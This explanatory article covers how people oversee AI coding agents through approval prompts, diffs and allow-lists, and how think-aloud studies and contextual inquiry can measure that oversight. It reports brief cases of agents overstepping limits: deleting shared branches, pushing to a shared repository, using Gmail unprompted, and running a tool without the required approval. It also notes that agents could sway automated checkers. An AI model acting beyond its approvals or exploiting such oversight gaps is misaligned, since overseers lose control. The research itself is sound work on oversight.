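# How people actually oversee AI agents: think-aloud studies, contextual inquiry and the evidence they are checked against

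## What overseeing an AI agent involves

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions with tools, such as running commands or editing files, to reach a goal a person has set. That person oversees the agent by directing and watching it, approving or refusing what it proposes, and checking and correcting the result. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues define oversight slightly more narrowly, as monitoring and intervening to reduce risk sufficiently. They say its effectiveness depends on whether the overseer can find out what is happening, has the power to change it, has self-control and has intentions that suit the role. For example, a programmer who doesn't understand a command the agent proposes can stop it, but has no good way of knowing whether she should.

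*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) classifies oversight by timing as anticipatory, synchronous or asynchronous. In an ordinary coding task, a person can do all three by setting limits before the agent starts, answering its requests while it works and reading what it produced afterwards.

### One coding task from start to finish

Suppose a programmer wants her company's login page to lock an account after five wrong passwords. She opens Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, in the project folder and types her request in a sentence. At this point she can see only her own request, which leaves out how long the lock lasts, whether it applies to administrators, and what message the customer gets. The agent will decide any details she doesn't specify. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adapts a case from the company's internal incident log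 in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (a branch is a separate line of work on the same code). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

She can ask for a plan first. According to Anthropic's documentation, in Claude Code's plan mode the agent reads files, runs commands to explore and writes a proposal, but normally cannot edit the source code until she approves. She can approve the plan and let the agent continue under an automated check, approve it and review each edit herself, or keep planning and say what to change. She can also open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it. The approval menu combines two decisions, whether the plan is right and how often the agent will stop for her afterwards, so someone in a hurry can choose how closely to supervise the agent without noticing.

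If she chooses to review each edit, the agent sends her approval prompts, each asking her to allow or refuse one action. It shows her the new lines it proposes for the file that handles logins, and she approves them. Then it asks to run the project's tests and shows her the command. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, write that a job like reorganising a login module can set off dozens of these prompts, one for each file write, shell command and call to an outside service. Between prompts, the screen shows the trace, a running record of the agent's steps, commands and stated reasoning. She can read along, interrupt, type a correction, or answer her email instead.

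When the agent stops, she turns to the diff, a display of the lines of code that the change adds and removes. She can edit the code by hand, send it back with instructions or discard it. The diff shows what changed, but it is little help in spotting what should have changed and didn't. If the company's phone app has its own route for logging in and the agent never found it, nothing in the diff will look wrong. The agent also reports that the tests pass. These are small programs that check whether the code behaves as expected, and she can read them and run them again. If the agent wrote the new tests too, a pass shows only that the code matches the agent's interpretation of her request, which may differ from what she meant.

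The last step is the merge, which makes the change part of the code the whole team shares. Usually a programmer opens a pull request, a page that gathers the diff, the test results and any discussion, and a colleague approves it. For some teams, this is becoming the main point at which a person looks at the change. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes research agents at the self-driving company Nuro that work overnight and have finished pull requests ready for review by morning.

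### How an approval prompt works

Whether an agent prompts the user for permission depends on the kind of action it is about to take. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network. Anthropic's documentation describes a built-in list of read-only commands, such as `ls` for listing files and `grep` for searching text, that normally run without a prompt. When the agent chains several commands together, every part needs permission. The software also prompts the user when it cannot fully parse a command or when a command is longer than 10,000 characters. The rules mostly match the text of a command and depend little on how much harm it could do, so a harmless test run and the deletion of a folder can produce the same kind of prompt. Anthropic thinks most prompts are for safe,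 routine commands.

The documentation shows a typical prompt. It has the title "Bash command" (Bash is a program that runs shell commands), the description "Run the test suite", the command itself, `npm test`, and a line stating that it requires approval. The description is there to explain the command, which is the only part that runs. When Anthropic's engineers built an automated checker to stand in for the human approver, they hid the agent's descriptions and commentary from it so that the agent could not persuade it to make a bad decision. A human approver lacks this protection and may well read only the description.

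Her possible answers differ mainly in how far they reach:

- "Yes" covers this one action.
- "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *" saves a rule that holds in every later session on that project, with the asterisk standing for any text. For changes to files, the equivalent permission lapses when the session ends.
- "No" refuses. If she types a reason, the agent receives it and carries on working; if she gives none, the agent usually stops.
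- On some prompts, another option approves the command and hands later decisions to the automated check.

People can also write "always" rules by hand, and broad ones allow many commands. The rule `git *` allows every command of git, the tool that keeps the history of the code. Because `devbox run` runs other commands, the rule `devbox run *` also allows `devbox run rm -rf .`, an attempt to delete everything in the current folder.

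Auto-approve settings let an agent act without asking the user for permission. Claude Code has a mode that auto-approves file changes inside the project, for people who would rather read the diff afterwards. Another mode drops nearly all permission prompts, and Anthropic recommends it only on isolated machines where the agent can do no damage. Some products now let an automated check decide by default whether to allow an action, as Claude Code began to do in August 2026.

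Wang and colleagues found approval prompts in 15 of the 21 production agent systems they examined in April 2026. The prompts do not all work alike, as Michael and Roesner (2026) found when they tested five commercial agents that May and June for *How Agents Ask for Permission*. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that fell under a permission, and users could not grant it in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, gave users no way to approve or deny actions, and it used Gmail freely. In the Claude chatbot, a tool set to "Needs approval" sometimes ran without it, in one case to create an email draft. Michael and Roesner could examine these products only from the outside, and the products change quickly. Still, they have good reason to worry that frequent prompts can make users seem to have more control than they do. This also makes users' behavior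 harder for researchers to interpret, because a person who never refused an action may never have had the chance.

### Two settings for comparison

Much of the evidence on how people check machines comes from settings where the machine only advises, such as code review. Before a merge, a programmer reads a colleague's diff and comments on it, and an AI assistant can now do part of the reading. It comments on particular lines, for example to warn that a value might be empty, and often suggests a fix. The reviewer sees the diff and the comments together. She can accept a suggestion, rewrite it, dismiss it or leave it alone, and the code doesn't change until somebody acts. She can make a mistake by following a bad comment or by assuming a line is fine because the assistant didn't comment on it.

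When a hospital doctor orders a drug in a patient's electronic record, software called clinical decision support compares the order with patient data and medical rules. It can warn the doctor that the patient has an allergy or that two of the drugs interact. The doctor can then cancel the order, change it, or override the alert, which means proceeding despite it, often after picking a reason from a list. This reverses the roles in an approval prompt, where a person reviews an action that an AI agent proposes, but in both cases the easiest response is a click that lets the work continue.

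### How checking fails

Researchers and vendors use several overlapping terms for what goes wrong at that click, and it helps to keep them apart.

Rubber-stamping is approving something without an evaluation that could have led to refusal, whatever the reason. For example, *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study on children's wards where two registered nurses had to sign for each medicine, calls the second check "performative at best". The wards were short of staff and time, and some staff saw no point in the check. One nurse said of a dose that had not changed for three shifts, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

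Habituation, a weakening response to a repeated signal, is one possible cause. A programmer reads her first ten approval prompts word for word, but by the fortieth she no longer takes in the text, although her opinion of the agent has not changed and she is no busier than before. Alert fatigue is a decline in attention to warnings because there are too many of them or most do not matter. Unlike simple habituation, it can extend to unfamiliar warnings. A doctor who has dismissed twenty trivial drug warnings in one morning starts dismissing all of them, including a kind she has never seen before. When the warnings are approval prompts, this is called approval fatigue. Habituation and alert fatigue are hard to distinguish in real work because signals that repeat often usually also seldom matter.

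Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. It does not require repeated use, so it can occur on the first day. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes clinicians who accept a system's guidance and stop looking for confirmation, an effect reportedly strongest when the guidance is that a case is normal. For example, a doctor might only glance at a scan that the software has marked clear.

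Complacency concerns how people monitor a system over time. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* finds that definitions generally agree on three elements. A person is monitoring an automated system, they monitor it less than some norm requires, and this makes performance worse. For example, after weeks without problems, a programmer might stop opening an agent's trace and not notice a mistaken deletion until the following afternoon.

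The mention of a norm matters because it means that a fast approval is not, by itself, evidence of poor oversight. A programmer who approves `npm test` in half a second, in her own project, for the thirtieth time, may have done all the evaluating the case required. If she recognised the command, knew it was safe and would have noticed a different one, none of the five terms applies to her. A colleague who clicks just as fast but would have approved anything is rubber-stamping, even though a record of his clicks would look the same as hers.

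### Work as prescribed and work as done

Ergonomists have long distinguished the work people are assigned from the work they do. *For a Psychosocial Approach to Decent Work* traces the idea to the French-speaking ergonomists Ombredane and Faverge, who separated the task an organisation sets from the activity by which a worker responds to it. *‘Medical clearance’ and referral to liaison psychiatry*, a study of psychiatric referrals in British hospitals, uses a later version with four parts. Work-as-prescribed is the formal description in policies and procedures, and work-as-done is what people carry out. Work-as-imagined is anyone's picture of their own or other people's work, and work-as-disclosed is what staff say they do. When programmers oversee an AI agent, the work-as-prescribed might be a company rule that they review every command. Their survey answers about that rule are work-as-disclosed,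 and only some form of observation can show the work-as-done.

The gap can be very wide even when compliance is high. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, cites observations by Westbrook and colleagues in which nurses performed the required double-check more than 90% of the time, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most checks, what the first nurse said or did had already primed the second, and these primed checks did not significantly reduce medication errors.

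Departing from the rule is not necessarily careless. *Guideline developers are not the only experts* points out that experienced family doctors sometimes skip a full set of vital signs for patients who do not have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and that this can be the right decision. The rule itself may also be at fault. In *Where the rubber meets the road*, Clay-Williams, Hounsgaard and Hollnagel (2015) note that a guideline can be difficult or impossible to follow when its writers misunderstand the work. A rule that programmers must study all of the several dozen prompts in each task could well be such a guideline.

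Laws that require human oversight are prescriptions too, and the protection they give depends on the work people then do. The best-known example is Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. Under the wording on the European Commission's *Article 14* page as of July 2026, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while the systems are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override an output, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. A separate article, as Langer and colleagues summarise it, requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Meeting these requirements doesn't guarantee that an overseer looks at what the system is doing. For some systems that identify people remotely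 from biometric data, Article 14 also requires at least two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Like the nurses' double-check, this safeguard depends on the two people checking separately.

*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law concentrates on providers and so does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, so Article 14 takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's client note, gives recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement as examples from Annex III. Annex III does not list ordinary coding agents.

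Lawmakers and companies have had little evidence for judging what overseers will actually do. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an exploratory study of developers who use software agents, most earlier research either tests people on artificial checking tasks or discusses oversight in general terms, and studies of real users in real settings have only just begun.

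## How think-aloud studies work and what they can miss

In a think-aloud study, people say what they are thinking while they do a task (a concurrent report) or while they watch a replay of it afterwards (a retrospective report). Psychologists developed the method to study problem solving, and Clayton Lewis at IBM brought it into software testing in the early 1980s. In studies of oversight, distinguishing an informed quick approval from a rubber stamp is close to the worst case for the method, for reasons psychologists worked out long before there were AI agents to supervise. Researchers might still hope to use it for this purpose because a record of clicks can't show the difference.

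### A session from start to finish

The researcher starts by choosing a task, such as adding an account lockout to a login page with a coding agent. The choice limits what the study can find. If the agent never makes a request that should be refused, the researcher won't learn whether the participant would have refused it.

Next, the researcher gives participants their instructions. In the script from the University of Edinburgh's *Human Computer Interaction* teaching material, the researcher asks them to say everything they are thinking from the moment they see the task until they finish it, without planning or explaining what they say, and to "act as if you were alone, speaking to yourself". In an oversight study, the researcher would also want to avoid words like "check" and "risky", which reveal what the study is about. Talking while working feels odd at first, so participants practise.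 In the Edinburgh script, the researcher demonstrates by working out aloud how many windows her mother's house has, and the participant then multiplies 120 by 8 aloud.

After that the researcher mostly keeps quiet. In the University of Waterloo's *ThinkAloud Tutorial*, the researcher invites questions but answers them only after the session, because the questions show what confuses people. When a participant falls silent, the researcher says "please keep talking". The reminder is short because a question such as "Why did you click that?" could prompt the participant to come up with an explanation they didn't have when they clicked. In *No Two Developers Think Alike* (2026), a study of programmers working with the AI assistant Copilot, the researchers reminded participants to keep talking when necessary and also had them look back on their work to fill the gaps.

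Researchers usually record the screen as well as the voice so that they can match each remark to what was happening. Software can produce the transcript, but somebody has to correct it. Coders then give each piece of the transcript a label from a codebook, which is a list of labels with rules for using them. In the sessions for *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026), people asked chatbots about health, and two coders corrected the automatic transcripts while watching the recordings. The coders labelled two transcripts independently, discussed their differences with the lead researcher, and revised the codebook until they fully agreed. Then they used it on the remaining sessions.

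A codebook has to fit the activity being studied. *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025) adapts an older list of programmers' actions by adding some that only make sense with an agent, such as following the steps it is taking. Transcribing and coding are slow, which *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (2025) gives as the reason traditional studies had only one or a few participants. That paper proposes using speech recognition and language models for both tasks, which would make large samples practical.

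### What people can put into words

The neutral instruction and the terse reminder are based on the theory Ericsson and Simon (1980) set out in *Verbal Reports as Data*. They proposed that people who think aloud report what they are attending to, and that this information is held in short-term memory. Short-term memory holds only a few items, perhaps four, and new items push out old ones. A person multiplying 17 by 45 passes through intermediate results such as 315 and can say them, while someone adding 3 and 4 retrieves 7 with no intermediate step to report. With practice, more tasks become like the addition. Their steps typically run about ten times faster and no longer pass through short-term memory, so the person can't report them.

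How far speaking disturbs thought depends on how much work goes into producing the words. Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels, which might look like this for a programmer with an agent:

- **Level 1.** She voices something that is already in words, for example muttering "five attempts, five attempts" while she looks for the line that sets the limit. The theory predicts no change in her thinking and no delay.
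- **Level 2.** She puts something into words that she had in another form, such as a visual impression that the diff is longer than it should be. This may slow her down and she may leave things out, but the course of her thinking should stay much the same.
- **Level 3.** She has to select, infer or explain, perhaps because the researcher wants to hear every risk she notices or a reason for each approval. To comply, she may have to think things she would not otherwise have thought, and these can change what she does next.

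The experiments they review mostly fit this account. Karpf had 40 people think aloud while they worked out which feature of a pair of letters determined the right answer, and 20 others worked in silence. People in both groups solved about the same number of problems, but those who talked took about 50% longer. Gagné and Smith asked people to give a reason for each move in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving disks between pegs. They needed fewer moves than people who gave no reasons, and did better on a harder version afterwards. Wilder and Harvey repeated the experiment but told some participants to state their reasons only to themselves. These participants improved just as much. Looking for a reason therefore seems to change how people work, whether or not they say it aloud.

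### Can people say why they acted?

Three years earlier, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) had argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments and choices. In one demonstration, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when asked about it directly.

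Nisbett and Wilson think people answer such questions from a theory about what usually causes a choice like theirs, and an onlooker would have much the same theory. The answer will be right if the real cause was noticeable and plausible, and wrong otherwise. They also cite an experiment by Maier, who helped people solve a puzzle with two hanging cords by casually setting one swinging. Some participants had earlier seen a different hint, which Maier had established was useless. They all credited that hint and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

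A programmer who approved an agent's bad command may explain that she was worn out by all the approval prompts. Approval fatigue is a plausible cause that many people have heard of, so she could give this answer whether or not it is true of her.

Ericsson and Simon don't dispute the findings, but they reply that the questions in these studies were often about information that had never been in the participant's memory. For example, a participant can't remember why she acted differently from people in another experimental group, because she never made the comparison. Other questions were about what she would have done in different circumstances, or came so late that she had probably forgotten the answer. Reports that people give during a task look much more accurate. In a card-sorting experiment by Dulany and O'Connell, people stated their rule on each trial and put the card where they had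 said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to, what they plan, and often the intermediate results of their thinking, while Ericsson and Simon accept that people invent reasons when they have none to remember. So a think-aloud study can support the claim that a programmer was wondering whether the tests would pass, but gives much weaker support to the claim that this is why she approved. Ericsson and Simon's reply also does little to defend interviews that ask "why did you approve that?", since people answered this sort of question wrongly in Nisbett and Wilson's studies.

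The form of a question also affects how strong the evidence is. According to Ericsson and Simon, the evidence that someone pursued a particular subgoal is weakest when they only say yes after the researcher names it, stronger when they name it themselves after being asked about subgoals in general, and strongest when they mention it unprompted. By the same logic, a "yes" to "did you check the command?" is very weak evidence, because a person can easily say it without remembering anything.

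### How much talking changes the work

Reactivity is a change in behavior caused by being studied or by having to speak. In 2011 Fox, Ericsson and Best pooled 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who spoke during a task with people who did it silently. Plain thinking aloud had an effect on performance that was indistinguishable from zero (a correlation of −0.03). People who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than silent ones, and every kind of reporting tended to make tasks take longer. Ericsson co-wrote both the theory and this test of it, but the test covers many studies and the pattern matches what he and Simon had predicted. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, a review, accepts the result but adds that the effect of thinking aloud may still depend on the task.

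Opposite effects can also average out to zero. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, had 24 students do four kinds of task, some silently and some while thinking aloud. Thinking aloud raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when students chose between two gambles, and lowered it by 14 points when they added three-digit numbers in their heads. Averaged over all four tasks, the difference was not significant. Ericsson and Simon's theory had implied that thinking aloud might change performance on a set of picture puzzles but not on the gambles, yet the puzzles showed no significant change. Russo and colleagues concluded that nobody can tell in advance which tasks thinking aloud will affect, and recommended including a silent group for comparison. An oversight study could compare how often talking and silent participants refuse an action, and how long they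 take to decide.

Russo and colleagues tentatively suggest that the students did better on the gambles because people try harder when they expect others to inspect their mistakes. If so, think-aloud studies of oversight are very vulnerable to this effect, because almost anyone can check an approval prompt more carefully when they expect to be watched.

In practice, many sessions are less careful than the ones in these experiments. Boren and Ramey observed usability testers at work, read their guidebooks, and reported in 2000 that the testers' methods departed from Ericsson and Simon's theory. *Practices and Challenges of Using Think-Aloud Protocols in Industry*, a later international survey of practitioners who test products with users, finds that most still ask probing questions during sessions, request particular kinds of content, and hold no practice session. Probing questions tend to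 produce Level 3 reports.

Asking participants questions as they work can be reasonable. A tester who wants to know why a button confuses people learns a lot by asking about it, and it does little harm if the question makes them more attentive. But in a study of how carefully people oversee an agent, attentiveness is what the researcher is trying to measure, so it is worth checking what the researchers said to participants before believing that the participants were careful.

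### Why rubber-stamping is hard to hear

Someone who rubber-stamps a request has no real evaluation to report and so may say nothing, but skilled people are silent too. Ericsson and Simon cite the psychologist Duncker's observation that people often leave unspoken the information that leads them straight to the right action. De Groot saw something similar when chess grandmasters considered their moves. A programmer who recognises `npm test` may therefore be just as quiet as one who is rubber-stamping, so researchers can't measure rubber-stamping just by counting silent approvals.

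Difficulty can also make people go quiet. *Temporal Assessment of Self-Regulated Learning by Mining Students' Think-Aloud Protocols* notes that a long silence may mean that the person is acting almost automatically or is under a heavy mental load. A programmer working out whether a long command will delete something could easily stop talking just when her oversight is best.

Duncker advised that a transcript is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains". If a programmer says "wait, that's the whole folder", the researcher has good evidence that she evaluated the request, but her silence would be hardly any evidence either way. The share of approvals with a spoken check is therefore not the share that received a check. Transcripts also overrepresent the prompts that made people stop, which are a minority.

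A think-aloud study may make people more careful than usual. An overseer who has to justify each approval needs something to say, and the easiest way to find it is to read the command. *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*, a study of physicians making diagnoses, acknowledges that thinking aloud could lead a physician to new inferences, and that having a researcher listen, even by telephone, could encourage responses that make a good impression.

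So think-aloud studies give better evidence of carelessness than of care. People who approve dangerous commands with a researcher sitting next to them probably do so alone as well, whereas careful behavior might disappear when the researcher leaves. But talking can also distract people, as it seems to have done in the mental arithmetic, so the study itself may cause some of the carelessness.

### Replays, screen recordings and eye tracking

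Researchers can also let people work in silence and ask for their thoughts afterwards, while they watch a replay. *Accessible Design in Integrated Development Environments* (2025), a study of students with ADHD, used retrospective reports partly so that participants could concentrate on the coding. *Cognitive processes of scientific problem-solving while using simulations* argues for concurrent reports, given during the task, because people looking back may add, drop or alter steps.

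Russo and colleagues measured this trade-off by asking students to recall their thoughts immediately after each problem. When the students saw only their answers, their reports contained 25% to 74% fewer statements than concurrent ones, depending on the task. When they were shown the problem again, they made 13.3 statements per mental addition problem, compared with 10.1 from students who had talked while working. Some of the extra statements were probably reconstructions of how one would do such a sum. On the picture puzzles, students made 15.0 statements when shown a replay of their own eye movements, compared with 4.6 when shown only their answers. But the replay instructions also asked why they had looked where they looked, which encourages people to make up reasons. Reporting afterwards didn't remove reactivity either, as accuracy changed on some tasks even though the students had worked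 in silence. They knew they would have to report, and may have prepared for it.

Approval prompts are especially hard to recall. Ericsson and Simon expect similar items to interfere with one another in memory, and they estimate that storing something new for the long term takes 8 to 10 seconds of processing. A participant who dismissed a prompt in half a second, among thirty others like it, is therefore unlikely to remember it well. When the replay reaches that prompt, she may read the command properly for the first time and sincerely report what she is thinking now instead of what she thought then. A researcher can reduce this problem by holding the replay soon after the work, stopping at only a few prompts, and asking "what do you remember thinking here, if anything?" It also helps to say that "nothing" is an acceptable answer.

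A screen recording does not depend on anyone's memory. It shows how long each prompt stayed open, whether the programmer scrolled to the end of the command, and whether she opened a file before she answered. The timings should come from silent sessions, because talking slows people down.

Eye tracking adds a record of where she looked, and researchers have used it with programmers reviewing code. It is most informative when it shows that she didn't look at something. If her gaze went from the agent's description to the "Yes" button without reaching the command, she can't have based her approval on reading the command. If she did look at the command, that proves less, because people can look at text without taking it in. *Comparing Eye-Tracking and Verbal Reports in L2 Reading Process Research* describes eye movements as indirect evidence of thinking, which researchers need other information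 to interpret. Neither kind of recording can show whether she would have refused a harmful command unless the agent proposes one.

### Coding three approval prompts

The transcript below is an invented example. The programmer is adding the lockout to her company's login page. The codebook has five labels: *silent*, *read* (she repeats words from the screen), *check* (she compares the action with something she knows or wants), *decide* (she announces a choice) and *surprise* (she reacts to an unexpected consequence).

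| Time | On the screen | What she says | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:10 | Prompt 1 appears: "Run the test suite", `npm test` | Nothing | Silent |
| 2:11 | She clicks "Yes" | Nothing | Silent |
| 3:02 | Prompt 2 appears: "Add helper package", `npm install login-guard` | "Never heard of that one." | Check |
| 3:09 | She opens the project's list of packages | "We've already got something that does this." | Check |
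| 3:15 | She clicks "No" | "So, no." | Decide |
| 4:40 | Prompt 3 appears: "Save changes", `git push origin main` | "Save changes, yep." | Read |
| 4:41 | She clicks "Yes" | "Fine." | Decide |
| 5:20 | The trace reports that the team's shared copy has changed | "Hang on, it's pushed that already?" | Surprise |

The coders then judge each prompt as a whole. Prompt 2 is easy to code because she checked the request and refused it. At prompt 3 she repeated the agent's description and apparently missed the command, which sends her changes to the team's shared copy of the code. Her surprise 39 seconds later is the best evidence that she had not understood what she was approving. Still, one coder might call this a rubber-stamp while another objects that she did read the description and would have refused if it had been alarming. They should code prompt 1 as "cannot tell", but if the codebook allows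 only "rubber-stamp" and "evaluated", they have to guess.

Suppose two coders independently sort 100 such episodes into those two categories and agree on 80. That sounds respectable, but they would agree on many episodes even if they assigned the labels at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If both coders use "rubber-stamp" for 30% of episodes, by chance they will both choose it in 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of episodes and both choose "evaluated" in 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so chance agreement is 0.58. With observed agreement of 0.80, kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52. The coders have achieved roughly half of the possible agreement beyond chance, which is "moderate" by a common rule of thumb. These figures have to come from the labels the coders chose before comparing notes, because coders who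 discuss every case until they agree will always get a kappa of 1.

The coders agreed less often about rubber-stamping than the 80% figure suggests. Both chose "rubber-stamp" for 20 episodes and "evaluated" for 60, and they split on the other 20. They therefore agreed on only half of the 40 episodes that at least one of them labeled "rubber-stamp". This problem can get worse when the label is rarer. If each coder had used "rubber-stamp" for just 10 episodes, they could still have agreed on 80 of the 100 without agreeing on a single rubber-stamp. Chance agreement would then be 0.82 and kappa about −0.11.

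The coders could raise kappa with a stricter rule, such as counting any silent approval within about a second as a rubber-stamp. They would agree on nearly all such cases, because the rule only requires timing the approval. Both would then label prompt 1 a rubber-stamp, but they still wouldn't know whether she had recognised `npm test`.

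## How contextual inquiry works and what a small sample can find

Contextual inquiry is a field method in which a researcher watches people do their own work where they normally do it, and discusses it with them as it happens. A programmer may approve `npm test` at a glance because she wrote the tests herself, because the machine holds nothing important, or because three other agents are waiting for her. Contextual inquiry keeps these circumstances, while a laboratory session with a set task removes most of them. The method grew out of software design in the late 1980s as a way to help designers understand the people they were designing for, not to measure how careful those people are.

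### The visitor as apprentice

Beyer and Holtzblatt (1997), in *Principles of Contextual Inquiry*, model the visit on apprenticeship. A master craftsman teaches by working while the apprentice watches and asks questions, so he never has to prepare a lesson. The researcher takes the apprentice's role because people are often better at doing their jobs than at describing them. In one of their examples, an interviewer asked a secretary how she started her day, and she said that she came in, checked her messages and got started. When she showed the interviewer, she looked for anything her boss had left on her chair, checked the answering machine and the fax for urgent messages, and only then made coffee. It hadn't occurred to her to mention her system for finding urgent work. A programmer who says she "reviews what the agent does" is giving the same kind of summary.

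Contextual inquiry adapts apprenticeship to research through four principles. The first is context, which means going to the workplace and collecting particular instances instead of generalisations. Beyer and Holtzblatt treat the word "usually" as a sign that someone is generalising. If a programmer says she usually reads the commands, the researcher asks to see the last one she approved.

Under the principle of partnership, the interviewer and the worker investigate the work together, alternating between watching and talking. In one visit, a man laying out a page drew a box around a line of text, moved the box, lined up more text against it and then deleted the box. The interviewer asked to see that again and learned that the man was using the box as a ruler.

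In interpretation, the visitor says what she thinks an action means and lets the worker correct her. One interviewer suggested to a salesman that his car was like a travelling office, and he replied that it was more like a travelling desk.

The last principle, focus, means deciding what to look for. A visitor interested in approval prompts will notice which commands a programmer allows, but could easily miss the chat message in which a colleague warns the programmer about the agent. Beyer and Holtzblatt therefore tell interviewers to ask more questions when something surprises them or when they catch themselves nodding in agreement.

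### A visit and its analysis

The 1997 text describes visits of two to three hours. A revised *Principles of Contextual Inquiry* (Holtzblatt and Beyer, 2017) shortens them to between 90 minutes and two hours. A visit starts with about 15 minutes of ordinary conversation, in which the researcher promises confidentiality, asks permission to record and gets an overview of the job. She then takes half a minute to explain the rules for most of the visit: she will watch and interrupt, and the worker can tell her to wait. In the last 15 minutes or so, she summarises what she has learned and the worker corrects it.

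During the visit the interviewer also asks to see artefacts, the things people make and use in their work, which help her learn about events she didn't see. In an example from Beyer and Holtzblatt, a woman said she had given a problem report to the word-processing staff. When the interviewer asked about the steps in between, it turned out that the woman had first read the report and sent a copy to another department, because a green sticker marked it as high priority.

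Within about two days of the visit, the researcher retells it from beginning to end to a small team in an interpretation session. The team questions her while one member types numbered notes that everyone can see and others draw diagrams of the work. They use green ink for official procedures and for anything the researcher heard about but didn't see. In a study of oversight, the green ink would separate the claim "we review every command" from the reviews she saw.

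After 15 to 20 visits, a team may have about 1,500 notes. To build an affinity diagram, they put the notes on a wall one at a time and place notes that raise the same issue together, without choosing categories beforehand. They label each small group in words a worker might use, then combine the groups into larger ones. Suppose one note describes a programmer who approves anything in a disposable copy of her project, and another describes a man who reads every command on the live server. The team might group these under "I check when I can't undo it". If they had started with the categories "careful" and "careless", they would probably have separated the two notes.

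The diagram shows which issues came up but gives little evidence of how common they are, because four notes under one label could all come from the same person.

### Interviews, usability tests and ethnography

An interview away from the work collects the kind of summary the secretary gave first. In a usability test, the researcher usually sets the task and looks for problems with the product, whereas in contextual inquiry the researcher watches the worker do their normal tasks. These tasks are realistic, but the agent may not request permission for anything dangerous during the visit.

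The Encyclopedia of Human-Computer Interaction distinguishes contextual inquiry from pure ethnographic observation because the researcher questions people about what they are doing. Ethnographers also tend to stay much longer, which lets them see how an organisation works and what happens on its bad days. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), an ethnography of an agency in Wisconsin, maps the whole life of a case and examines how two algorithms affected social work practice, the agency's administration and frontline decisions, which is far more than a researcher could see in a two-hour visit to one desk.

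### Watching someone oversee agents

A programmer may have several agents working in different windows. A visiting researcher would note which window she watches, which agents are waiting for her, and how she learns that one has stopped. An agent might wait an hour for an answer if she has turned off notifications. With notifications on, an approval prompt may reach her during a video call, and she may answer it without leaving the call. A screen recording of only the agent's window would show a quick approval but not the reason for it.

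The programmer's settings file is especially useful because it records decisions she made on other days. Its allow-list holds any "always" rules. If the visitor finds `git *` there, she can ask the programmer what she was doing when she added it. The programmer may have been tired of approving harmless commands. Or a colleague may have written the file and she may never have opened it, in which case she didn't decide to trust those commands, although a usage log would show them running with her apparent permission.

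The visitor would also ask who answers for mistakes. It matters whose name is on the pull request, who gets called if customers can't log in, and what happened the last time an agent broke something. A programmer may check less when she knows a colleague will review the change, and the colleague may assume she has already checked it.

Some agents run for hours, and a visitor can't usefully sit beside someone who is doing other work or has gone home. For rare events and long projects, the method relies on records that people can walk through afterwards. The visitor might watch the programmer start the agent, leave, and come back when she reviews the result. They can then use the trace to reconstruct what the agent did in between, though it may not show that she approved a command from her phone. Holtzblatt and Beyer advise asking about a past occasion instead of what someone would do next,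 because people invent answers to the second question.

Confidential code is a harder problem because a company may forbid recordings or refuse to let outsiders in. The visitor can take notes that leave out the code, or the programmer can work on a public project during the visit, but then the visitor may miss the work where mistakes do the most harm. A researcher employed by the company can get access more easily, although programmers may then worry that their manager will hear about their shortcuts. Field studies probably overrepresent organisations that don't mind a visitor, and these may well have better habits.

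### How the visitor affects the work

Beyer and Holtzblatt write that people "become sensitized to their own work" during a visit. This helps designers because workers start pointing out things the visitor would have missed. But by the second hour, a programmer may be reading commands mainly because the visitor keeps asking about them. Having a stranger watch her screen may also change her behavior, in addition to any effect of speaking aloud.

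Holtzblatt and Beyer deny that sharing interpretations biases the data. They argue that people in the middle of an activity find a wrong description uncomfortable and correct it, as the salesman did. This is plausible for how someone arranges a car but much less convincing for "so you check what the command does before you approve it", because agreeing makes the programmer look competent and disagreeing means admitting that she doesn't check. The visitor would do better to describe only what she saw ("you clicked yes after about a second") and save her interpretations for the end.

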